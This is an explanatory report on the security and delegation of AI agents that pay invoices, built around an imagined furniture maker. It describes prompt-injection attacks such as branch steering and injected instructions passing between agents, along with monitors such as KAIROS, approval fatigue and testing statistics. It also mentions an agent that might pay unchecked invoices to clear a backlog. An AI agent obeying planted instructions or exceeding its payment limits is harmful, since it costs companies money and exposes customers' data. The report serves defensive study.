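CaMeL does not verify that the invoice is genuine. If a forged invoice matches a real order, the plan goes ahead, and only a rule about the account number can prevent the payment to the fraudster. An attacker can also influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake notice and went to the attacker's website.

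Someone also has to write the rules and keep them current. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the rules as "temporally local", which is a drawback for a limit that spans many payments, such as a daily total. The company would do better to enforce that limit in the payment system.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions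 and data to each other separately.

#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can finish, but estimates of how much vary widely.

| Test | Models | Fall in harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 44.7 points (82.7% to 38.0%) |
| Hempel and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 46.6 points (87.0% to 40.4%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 15 open models, mostly small | 34.5 points (59.4% to 24.9%) |
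| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Five models, in teams of agents | 21.6 points on average |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 only | 13.4 points on average |

The privileged model has to write a working program without seeing the data, and weak models are bad at this. Xu and colleagues found that one small model failed to produce a program that would run in 68% of tasks. Stronger models do better, which probably explains part of why the loss in the last row is smaller. But Peters-Gill and colleagues used different tasks from the others, told the models in advance what each tool would return, and set no security rules, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

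Most of the tasks that failed in tests of CaMeL needed a step that the agent could identify only after reading something. Paying an invoice seldom needs such a step, because the process is the same every time. A company could even have a programmer write the plan once. The averages therefore probably overstate how much CaMeL would hinder the furniture maker's agent.

Even a strong model may benefit from CaMeL, whose value lies in protecting against attacks nobody has tried yet. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5. Those attacks were fixed, however, so the results don't show how well either model would resist new ones.

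### Holding doubtful actions

Later designs are meant to keep most of CaMeL's protection while letting the agent change its plan as it works. KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues published in October, is probably the strongest of 2026. Its main idea is that a monitor can wait to judge a proposed action, as long as it does so before the action becomes irreversible.

1. The agent runs in a sealed-off virtual computer, and every file change or network request has to pass a monitor outside it.
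2. The monitor releases an action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, came from sources the company trusts and the data may go to that destination. It refuses anything the company has expressly forbidden.
3. It holds everything else. The agent carries on as if the action had happened, working on a provisional copy of the files.
4. Before a held action takes effect, a person or a second model sees the original task, the source of each value and what the agent did next, and then releases or refuses it.

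On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as without protection and more than twice as many as with CaMeL. When Hempel and colleagues had the monitor refuse doubtful actions instead of holding them, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. Nearly all the gain in usefulness over CaMeL therefore came from waiting for more evidence.

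The results are limited because Hempel and colleagues ran each test once, mostly with old models, and simulated the tools instead of sending real files and payments through the virtual computer. An attacker who rewrote their instructions over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time. The attacks that still worked were on tasks in which a document determines what happens next, because the second model mistook the document's instructions for the user's wishes.

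Paying an invoice is such a task. The furniture maker could declare the supplier file a trusted source and invoices untrusted. KAIROS would then release a payment to the account on file but hold one to an account that appears only in the PDF. An explicit rule against paying unlisted accounts would be safer, because the second model cannot overrule it.

*ATrust*, published in November, kept attack success rates between 0.18% and 4.48% across ten combinations of model and benchmark. In eight of them, the protected agent finished more tasks under attack than the unprotected one. CapLite, a stricter design by Xu and colleagues, allows a payment only if the user's own request states the payee and the amount, or the user confirms them. A clerk paying invoices may therefore have to type these details for each one, which is a good part of the agent's job. None of 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded,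 but the agents completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% when unprotected.

### What human approval adds

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an agent does. The best data on how well this works comes from coding agents, which ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

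Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one of the approval requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

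The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed. Under these conditions, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of the 1,053).

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with its classifier. The testers were also working on other people's projects, so they had less to lose than a finance director approving a payment. Still, the decline over a session is a warning for any company that asks one clerk to approve hundreds of payments a day.

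People oversee agents better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans. By contrast, people tend to skip long logs.

#### What the approver needs to see

An approver cannot catch a false payee from a screen that shows only "Packaging firm, $8,400", because the name and the amount are both correct. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect and its destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For a supplier payment, the approver needs:

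- the account number on the payment next to the one on file, with any difference marked
- the name of the account holder, if the bank can supply it
- the date of the last change to the supplier's details, and who requested it
- the original invoice and email, not the agent's summary of them

Software other than the agent has to fetch these items, because a deceived agent could supply false ones. The approver also needs time to call the supplier on the old number, and must be free to refuse the payment. If routine payments to payees on the approved list skip her review, she might see three unusual payments a week instead of three hundred, and can check each one carefully.

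### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies want evidence that a customer authorised what an agent bought. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides this through mandates, which are records the user signs with a secret cryptographic key. A user who is present can sign for specific goods at a specific price. A user who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a type of product and a maximum price, and the agent may buy anything that meets them.

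A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed exactly these terms and that nobody has altered them since. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to buy something else, the agent has no mandate for it, and the seller or the payment company can refuse the purchase.

The signature does not prove that the terms were wise or that the signer had the facts. Suppose the finance director signs a mandate to pay packaging invoices up to $10,000 this month. A forged invoice for $8,400 would be within the limit. Naming the supplier's account number in the mandate would block the forgery, unless she copied the number from a fraudster's notice about a change of bank. The money would then go to the wrong person despite her genuine signature. A signature also cannot prove that the goods exist or that the signing key wasn't stolen.

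OpenAI similarly says that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. A mandate helps most when its terms are narrow and the signer has checked them against a source the fraudster could not have written. A mandate also makes it easier to settle afterwards who agreed to what.

### Whether limits defeat the purpose

Critics can reply that a company that restricts an agent this tightly gives up the autonomy it wanted. The people who design such limits partly agree. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider this trade-off worthwhile.

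How high the price is depends on the task.

| Task | What tight limits take away | What the agent can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paying matching invoices from known suppliers | Very little, since the payee and price are already on file | Nearly all of the work |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | The final decision | Collect the documents and start the waiting period |
| Refunding customers | Large refunds, and refunds to a new card | Small refunds to the original card |
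| Answering email with access to company files | Sending files or private details to strangers | Sort messages, draft replies and send standard answers |
| Researching or using a computer freely | Much of the freedom to change plans | Public research without private data |
| Running a shop | New suppliers and large orders | Reorder known goods within a budget |

Limiting where an invoice agent can send money takes away little of its value. The agent doesn't need discretion over payments to save the clerk's time, because it does that by reading and matching documents, which the limits don't affect. Similarly, a shop that lets its agent refund up to $50 to the card the customer paid with may settle most complaints without a person, and a customer who talks the agent into a refund he isn't owed gains little.

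For open-ended work, the objection is much stronger. Foerster and colleagues found that their protected agents kept at most 57% of leading models' performance at operating a computer. KAIROS also reduces performance more on tasks whose steps nobody can know in advance. On a test of such tasks, the agent completed 37.1% under attack with KAIROS and 55.5% without it, although attacks succeeded far less often with KAIROS. Hempel and colleagues found that the agent kept 90% of its usefulness when it had to continue past one held action, but only 62% when it had to continue past two or more.

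The fourth premise therefore fails for narrow tasks in which the company already holds a trusted record to check against. It still applies to an agent that roams the web with access to private files, because the limits that would make it safe would also stop it from doing much of what its owner wants. A company can often avoid choosing between safety and usefulness by having one agent search the web without private data and another use the files without reading strangers' text. This protects the company only if the agents treat what they pass to each other as data, not as instructions. In the three-agent experiment, the job applicants' details were treated as instructions.

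## Deciding how much to delegate

Limits cap how much a company can lose on a task, but whether the task is worth delegating also depends on how often the company would lose money and what it would gain in return. The answer can differ between tasks that the same agent performs, so the company has to decide on each one separately. It can start by estimating how much deception would cost in a month.

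### The expected loss

For one task, the estimate is

expected monthly loss = hostile items received × chance that each deceives the agent × chance that later checks miss it × loss per success

Suppose the furniture maker has set no payment cap. It receives 10 hostile invoices a month, and each has a 2% chance of deceiving the agent. Later checks miss 20% of the resulting payments, and each one that gets through costs $50,000. The company should expect to lose

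10 × 2% × 20% × $50,000 = $2,000 a month

The table changes one or two of these figures at a time and keeps the 2% throughout.

| Situation | Hostile invoices | Share that checks miss | Loss per success | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10 | 20% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 payment cap | 10 | 20% | $2,000 | $80 |
| No cap, more attacks | 200 | 20% | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| $2,000 cap, more attacks | 200 | 20% | $2,000 | $1,600 |
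| No cap, useless checks | 10 | 100% | $50,000 | $10,000 |

To cut the $2,000 to $80 without a cap, the company would need an agent that falls for only one hostile invoice in 1,250. In the last row, the approver misses everything the agent missed.

The furniture maker can work out the loss per successful attack from its payment limits. It can measure the chance that the agent accepts a forged invoice, and the chance that the clerk then approves it, by planting forged invoices of its own, with a block at the bank so that no money moves. The number of hostile invoices is the hardest to estimate, because the company can count only those that somebody recognised.

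That number also depends on how much a fraudster can steal. In the example, a hostile invoice has a 0.4% chance of getting past both the agent and the checks, so it is worth $200 on average to the fraudster without a cap and $8 with one. If a convincing forgery costs him $50 to prepare, only the uncapped agent is worth attacking. A company that raises its cap should therefore expect more attacks, and should not estimate its new losses from the old number of attacks. Lowering a cap deters attacks less reliably. If 1,000 companies use the same agent, the fraudster can spread the $50 over all of them, which makes even $8 per invoice a good return.

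An average can hide a loss that the company would not survive. In this example, an average loss of $2,000 a month means no loss in most months and a loss of $50,000 about once every two years. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of emptying a $2 million account, the average would also be $2,000, but the company would have an 11% chance of losing the $2 million within ten years. Losses may also come in clusters, since an agent that pays one forgery will probably pay copies of it. The company should decide the largest loss it can afford and set its limits below that before it compares averages.

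### Benefits and human error

Whether to let the agent pay invoices depends partly on how often the clerk who would otherwise do the work would fall for a forgery. Suppose the agent saves 60 hours of her time a month, worth $1,800 at $30 an hour. Without a cap, that is less than the agent's expected loss of $2,000. But if the clerk pays 5% of hostile invoices, and later checks miss the same 20%, the company should expect to lose $5,000 a month through her.

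The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement of it. A $2,000 cap would also reduce the clerk's expected loss, from $5,000 to $200, so comparing a capped agent with an uncapped clerk would credit the agent with savings that come from the cap. With both capped, the agent saves $1,800 in time and $120 in fraud. A full comparison would add the cost of running the agent and of the mistakes each makes without being deceived.

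Human error can be surprisingly common when measured. *Rise of AI managers* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2025) reports that staff at Lloyds, a British bank, sent customers' emails to the right team only 43% of the time, while a new AI tool got 93% right. The tool only sorts emails, so it isn't an agent, and Lloyds had cut the number of categories from more than 70 to 18, which probably explains some of the improvement. Still, a bank that compared the tool with perfection rather than with its staff might have rejected it for the 7% it got wrong.

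### What clean tests prove

The chance that a hostile invoice deceives the agent has to come from tests, and people easily read too much into a test in which every attack fails. If attacks succeed at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

If attacks succeeded 1% of the time, there would be a 4.9% chance of seeing no successes in 300 tests. A company that sees none in 300 tests can therefore rule out success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates such as 0.5%. A careful company would use 1% in the loss formula rather than zero, which gives an expected loss of up to $1,000 a month without a cap.

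| Highest success rate the company will accept | Clean tests needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Limits reduce the amount of testing a company needs. Suppose the furniture maker will accept an expected loss of $400 a month from 10 hostile invoices. With the $2,000 cap, it can tolerate an attack success rate of 10%, and it needs 29 tests without a successful attack to establish that the rate is no higher. Without the cap, it can tolerate only 0.4%, which takes 748 such tests.

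The calculation covers only attacks like the ones tried, and 300 small variations on one forgery are not 300 independent tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists two requirements beyond having enough tests: the test inputs must represent what the system will meet in use, and success must carry over to inputs outside the test. Attackers make both harder to meet because they look for whatever the testers left out.

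Clean tests are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a company thinks attacks are equally likely to have a success rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean tests would lower its estimate of the chance that the true rate is 0.1% from 50% to only about 44%. Tests that better distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones help much more than additional ordinary tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign of that kind is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary clean tests. For the furniture maker, a week with a skilled tester who adapts to the agent may be more useful than another thousand stock attacks.

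#### Ten clean approvals

Many companies would rather rely on experience than on tests, so they let an agent act alone after a person has approved its work a set number of times. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) examines the common rule of ten clean approvals. After ten successes in a row, the chance that the eleventh action fails is about 8% if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, but ten successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

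Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes software that controls agents' actions, though their criticisms also apply to their own method. Pheo's software resets the count of consecutive approvals to zero whenever a person rejects an action. An agent that fails 2% of the time would need about 965 reviews on average to reach 149 approvals in a row. That might be bearable for supplier invoices, which arrive every day, but not for a task that comes up twice a month.

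A deeper problem with reviewed work as evidence is that a good record may reflect the clerk's skill at catching the agent's mistakes, and she will no longer be checking once the agent acts alone. Taneja and Weber know of no way to solve this from the record of approvals alone. The furniture maker can partly solve it by recording the agent's proposals before the clerk sees them and by mixing its own forged invoices in with the real ones.

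An agent with a failure rate of only 0.5% is almost certain to fail at least once in 1,000 unattended actions. A company that wants at most one failure a quarter therefore has to calculate the failure rate it can accept from the number of actions the agent will take in that time.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

Test results are evidence about a particular combination of model, tools and data, and that evidence weakens when any of these changes. The company can use the loss formula to help identify what it has to check again.

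A new model mainly changes the chance that the agent is deceived. It may respond differently to every forgery in the old tests, and it may be easier to deceive than the model it replaces. Attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, succeeded more often than attacks on its predecessor. A new tool can raise the loss from each successful attack, since an agent that could only pay approved suppliers may now also be able to issue refunds. A new data source, such as a portal where suppliers edit their own details, gives outsiders another way in, so the number of hostile items may rise. It may also undermine a later check that relies on the same portal.

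Some evidence remains valid when a company switches to a new model. If the bank enforces a payment cap, the cap stays the same, so the company still knows the most it could lose while it repeats its tests. It should reuse its old forgeries in those tests and add new ones, because developers may have trained the new model against well-known attacks.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter in The Business Times, argues that as an agent takes on new tasks, banks should revisit when it has to consult a person. A rule that sends every payment above $2,000 to a clerk may suit supplier invoices but not refunds, where a $300 payment to the wrong person may already be large.

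### A ladder of delegation

For each task, an agent can move up the four degrees of autonomy one at a time, from looking things up to acting alone. An engineer who claims to have built agents for banks, quoted in Evident's *Agentic AI's generation gap*, wrote, "You have to earn the right to automate the complicated stuff." The table lists the evidence the furniture maker might require before each move up, and the events that should move the agent back down.

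| Step | Evidence required first | Events that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | A list of everything the agent can read and who can write to it; tests that try to make it leak data | The agent discloses something it shouldn't, or gains an untested data source |
| Recommending | Results on past invoices with known answers, including forgeries, at least as good as the clerks' | Its error rate rises above theirs, or it misreports what a document contains |
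| Acting after approval | Planted forgeries that measure what the agent and the approver each miss; attempts to break the payment limits | The approver misses planted forgeries, or starts approving within seconds |
| Acting alone up to a cap | Enough clean tests for the loss the company will accept; a worst case it can afford; a working way to stop the agent | A confirmed deception, a change of model or tool, an unexplained payment, or a run of refused payments |

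A company can then raise the cap in stages. It needs new evidence before each increase, because a higher cap raises both the loss from each successful attack and the number of attacks to expect.

A company should take the agent off the last step after a single confirmed deception, even if it had budgeted for an occasional loss. An attack that has worked once will probably work again on the same agent, so the old estimate of 2% doesn't apply until somebody has found the cause. The agent can return to that step once it resists that attack and others like it.

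Some actions should never reach the last step. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, 13 of 33 types of action always need a person, however good the agent's record, because they can't be undone. These include destructive commands and changes to who has access to a system. At the furniture maker, changing a supplier's bank details belongs on such a list, since one wrong change can misdirect every later payment.

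The company also has to name the person who can reduce an agent's autonomy. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that an agent's capabilities are only part of the decision, and that banks must also establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. If the manager who gets credit for the agent's savings also makes this decision, she may wait too long to reduce its autonomy. The company also needs people who can still do the work. If it dismisses all its accounts clerks when the agent starts to act alone, it will find it very hard to take that autonomy away.

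### How BNY and DBS review their agents

Two banks have built something like the middle of this ladder. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that BNY's agents have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. Microsoft's case study *The making of a frontier firm* (May 2026) reported that the bank had nearly 140 agents, each with a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

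BNY deliberately gave its first digital employee for payments a single narrow task. The agent reads the address on a cross-border payment, works out, for example, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Checks that took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open investigations in payments have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft's case study does not report how many wrong corrections got through, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in publicising good results because it supplies BNY with software.

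The agents' managers watch a dashboard of volume, processing times, missed transactions and approval outcomes, and the bank is developing formal scorecards. These measures suit ordinary work, but volume and speed would look just as good if a forged document had deceived the agent. Approval outcomes can also mislead. Because reviewers were used to the old way of working, they sent back some of the payment agent's responses that weren't wrong. A company that counts every rejection as a failure would delegate too little to a good agent, so somebody has to check the rejections too.

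At DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia, a chain of 70 to 80 agents drafts the memos that staff use to decide on loans to large companies. A manager questions the system about its conclusions and asks for evidence. According to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, the bank limits how many steps a chain can take, puts checks between the stages, and has switches to shut agents down. It also wants the process to halt for review if anything departs from expected behaviour. In The Business Times' *CEO Tan Su Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*, Tan says DBS keeps a register of all its agents and evaluates them.

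DBS will not yet let agents act without a human check. Nimish Panchmatia, its chief data and transformation officer, said that agents' capabilities are advancing five times as fast as the means to control them, a figure he offered "for argument's sake" rather than as a measurement. WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026) reports that the bank has nonetheless expanded its credit agents from a pilot with 150 participants to about 1,500 staff, aiming to cut the time spent on credit assessments by almost a third. A company can therefore get more out of an agent by letting more people use it, without giving it more autonomy.

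PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) treats the two banks as examples of the same approach. In both tasks described here, a person still makes the important decision, so neither bank's experience is evidence about agents that act alone.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official advice on delegation is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's ASD and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published on May 1, 2026. It divides the risks of agents into five classes.

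| Class of risk | What goes wrong | Example at the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | The invoice agent can edit the supplier file |
| Design and configuration | The company sets the system up insecurely, for instance by checking permissions only at start-up | A scheduling tool keeps access it no longer needs |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent pays unchecked invoices to clear a backlog |
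| Structural | A failure spreads between connected agents and tools | A stock agent relies on a false delivery record from the invoice agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which part of the system caused an action | Three agents handled a payment, and their logs don't match |

The guidance illustrates privilege risk with an imaginary procurement agent. To reduce friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

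The organisation made two mistakes, each of which raised a term in the loss formula. It allowed broad access, which increased the loss per successful attack, and it had no check that could tell the attacker's payments from the agent's own, which raised the chance of missing them to nearly 100%. Testing the model against forged invoices would not have revealed either mistake, because the attacker came in through a tool.

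The agencies recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation increases an agent's access and autonomy step by step and withdraws them after failures. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The document is less clear about how far an agent's access and autonomy may eventually extend. Its introduction says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", while its conclusion advises "beginning with" such tasks, which implies that others may follow. The agencies most likely intend the stricter rule to apply for now. They want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

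The guidance warns that results from current evaluations may change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. This is a serious objection to any plan that gives agents more authority based on test results. The best answer is to rely on tests as little as possible, by setting a cap low enough that the company could afford the loss even if the tests were badly wrong.

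The guidance sets no threshold for low risk, but it recommends classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, which a company can do with its own figures. A $2,000 payment to a known supplier is probably low-risk, while an unlimited payment to a new account is not. The agencies also suggest asking whether the organisation needs the process at all. If the furniture maker pays its packaging firm the same amount every month, a standing order would be enough, and a deceptive PDF could not change it.

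### The case for moving faster

Companies that wait also give up the possible benefits of agents. Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, said in July 2026 that adopting AI and embedding it in a company would be "the differentiator" for many firms, as Ni (2026) reports in *BNY*. Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorgan Chase's chief data and analytics officer, told Evident that agents could give a bank the equivalent of "10,000 more people in your business at zero cost tomorrow". *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's reading of the Five Eyes document, notes that the document does not have the force of law. The firm advises companies to weigh the guidance against their other priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk, but adds that the guidance may influence what regulators expect.

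The benefits are real but hard to measure. OpenAI (2025), another of BNY's suppliers, reports that the bank cut the time it spends on legal review by 75%. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating banks' claims about AI adoption skeptically, because there is no clear way to define adoption or measure the return on investment. Heitsenrether's "zero cost" also leaves out the cost of having people review the agents' work and the losses when the agents fail.

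In Singapore, the disagreement is about how tight the limits should be. Ravi Menon, former head of the country's central bank, wants banks and wealth managers to curb agents' autonomy over clients' money, and asks why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. Alvin Tan, a minister of state, also wants guardrails in finance but says they must be proportionate to the risk (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). These views conflict less than they seem to, because portfolio managers' limits depend on what they are trading, and an agent's limits can likewise depend on its task.

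In the invoice example, each month the furniture maker delays using an agent with the $2,000 cap costs it about $1,900 in clerk's time and avoidable fraud, or more than $11,000 over six months. That is a good reason to finish the tests quickly and let the agent start on small invoices, but not to remove the cap. Removing it would save little more of the clerk's time and would raise the agent's expected loss from $80 to $2,000 a month, even if no more fraudsters noticed the change.

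## What employees and customers need to know

The furniture maker has chosen to risk its own money, the $80 a month it expects to lose through a capped agent, but its employees and customers haven't chosen to take any risk. A clerk may be blamed for a payment she never saw, and the agent may give a customer's address to a stranger. Both employees and customers need to know what the agent can do in their name and who pays if someone deceives it.

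### Agents that act under an employee's account

An AI agent that works inside a clerk's browser can use any site she is logged in to. If a line hidden in an email leads it to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier file will show that she made the change, and an investigator may be unable to tell her clicks from the agent's. Giving the agent its own account solves most of this problem.

Employees may also connect unapproved agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that large American banks have found unvetted agents in customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their usernames and passwords. An employee with a backlog could likewise give an untested agent her work login, and with it all her authority. Staff therefore need a clear rule about which agents they may use.

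When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person barely controlled the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Most testers in Anthropic's approval experiment missed a dangerous command. When most people would make the same mistake, punishing whoever was on duty will not prevent the next one.

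It would be fairer to hold an employee responsible only for what she could see and had the time and authority to refuse. She is at fault if she approved a payment when the screen showed two different account numbers, but if it showed only "Packaging firm, $8,400", whoever designed the approval step is at fault. The company should put this rule in writing before anything goes wrong, because afterward the manager who bought the agent will have a motive to blame the employee.

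#### What to teach staff

Staff who work with the invoice agent should know which accounts and tools it uses, which outsiders can write to it, its payment limits, and which decisions they still make themselves. They should also know that the agent's explanations are not proof.

A training course alone will probably not achieve much, given how little phishing training helped at the American healthcare organisation. Practice may work better. The company can plant a forged invoice, immediately tell the approver whether she caught it, and show her which detail showed it was forged. These results should stay out of her disciplinary record, or she may start refusing anything unusual to protect herself.

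Anyone who sees the agent's work should be able to pause it without asking a manager, since an unnecessary pause usually costs little. A clerk who suspects a deception could follow these steps:

1. Pause every copy of the agent, because the others may have received the same invoice.
2. Ask the person responsible for its accounts to cancel its credentials, which may keep working after the agent stops.
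3. Call the bank to try to recall the payment.
4. Keep the original email, the attachment and the log.
5. Report what happened to a named person, even if it turns out to be a false alarm.

#### Too much reliance and too little

People can rely too heavily on an agent, as Anthropic's testers did over a long session, but they also reject good systems. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who saw an algorithm make a forecasting error lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same error. BNY's reviewers similarly sent back some of the payment agent's correct answers.

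Employees' reluctance to trust an agent can be a sensible response to how their company assigns blame. If the clerk is punished when the agent pays a forged invoice, while her manager gets the credit for the hours saved, she has good reason to recheck every invoice. The company then loses much of the 60 hours a month it hoped to save. It can measure both needless rejections and missed forgeries by planting genuine invoices that look odd and forgeries that look normal, then counting how many of each the approver gets wrong.

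### When an agent's words bind the company

Customers have a different problem, because they rely on an agent they did not choose and cannot inspect. The best-known ruling on what a company owes them is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt relied on this and paid about C$1,630 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy excluded claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating that policy.

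Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct information was on its website and that its contract terms protected it. The tribunal called the first argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of a website the airline was responsible for.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to establish five things:

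- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue or misleading.
- It had made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

The tribunal found for Moffatt on all five. It saw no reason why a customer should trust one page of a website more than another, or check one against the other. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

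The ruling has limited force. It came from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools. The tribunal also never decided whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline did not explain how its chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on.

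The requirement of reasonable reliance matters most when an agent has been deceived. If the furniture maker's agent wrongly tells an honest customer that she has 60 days to return a chair, she has a case much like Moffatt's. But a customer who sends 140 messages to persuade the agent that everything is free, as the Wall Street Journal's reporter did, could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on its answer.

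#### Promises and contracts

*Moffatt* concerned a false statement, and the law is less certain about when an agent's actions create a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority judged any mistake by what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That reasoning suits a program that always responds to the same input in the same way, but nobody who sets up a language model can know in advance which contracts it will agree to.

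In the registration statement for its stock market listing, quoted in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions could bind its user or the company deploying it.

In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally barred xAI from spreading a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, about how the campaign group Campact is funded. The order extended a developer's responsibility for its chatbot's words beyond customers. But the case did not involve a contract or a customer relying on what the chatbot said, so it does not settle when a shop is bound by its agent's promise.

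### When a company's agent discloses a customer's data

Suppose a fraudster messages the furniture maker's agent, claims to be a customer, and asks it to resend her last order confirmation. The agent sends him her name, address and phone number. He can now call her about a real order and ask her to pay again.

In Britain and the European Union, data protection law places most of the legal responsibility on the furniture maker, because it decided how to use her data. It must protect the data with suitable security and tell her about a leak that puts her at high risk. She can claim compensation for distress as well as lost money. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a hacked organisation has to prove its security was appropriate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. The furniture maker therefore could not escape liability just by pointing out that a criminal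 had deceived its agent.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests how well AI models follow a bank's conduct rules, some of which paraphrase European law. Under these rules, an assistant may not disclose account information until the customer's date of birth and last card digits match the bank's records. It also may not tell a spouse anything unless the spouse is a joint holder or registered representative. How well the same model followed the rules depended on the software around it. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that protected customers' data in one product will do so in another.

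American law protects the customer less evenly because it has no general federal equivalent of the European rules. State laws on data breaches mostly require notice only for particular kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, so a leaked address and order history may not qualify. To sue in federal court, she would also usually have to show concrete harm.

Even where the law favors a customer, she may bear part of the loss. If a fraudster calls her after a data leak and she pays him, she has to connect the call to the leak, which she may never have heard about.

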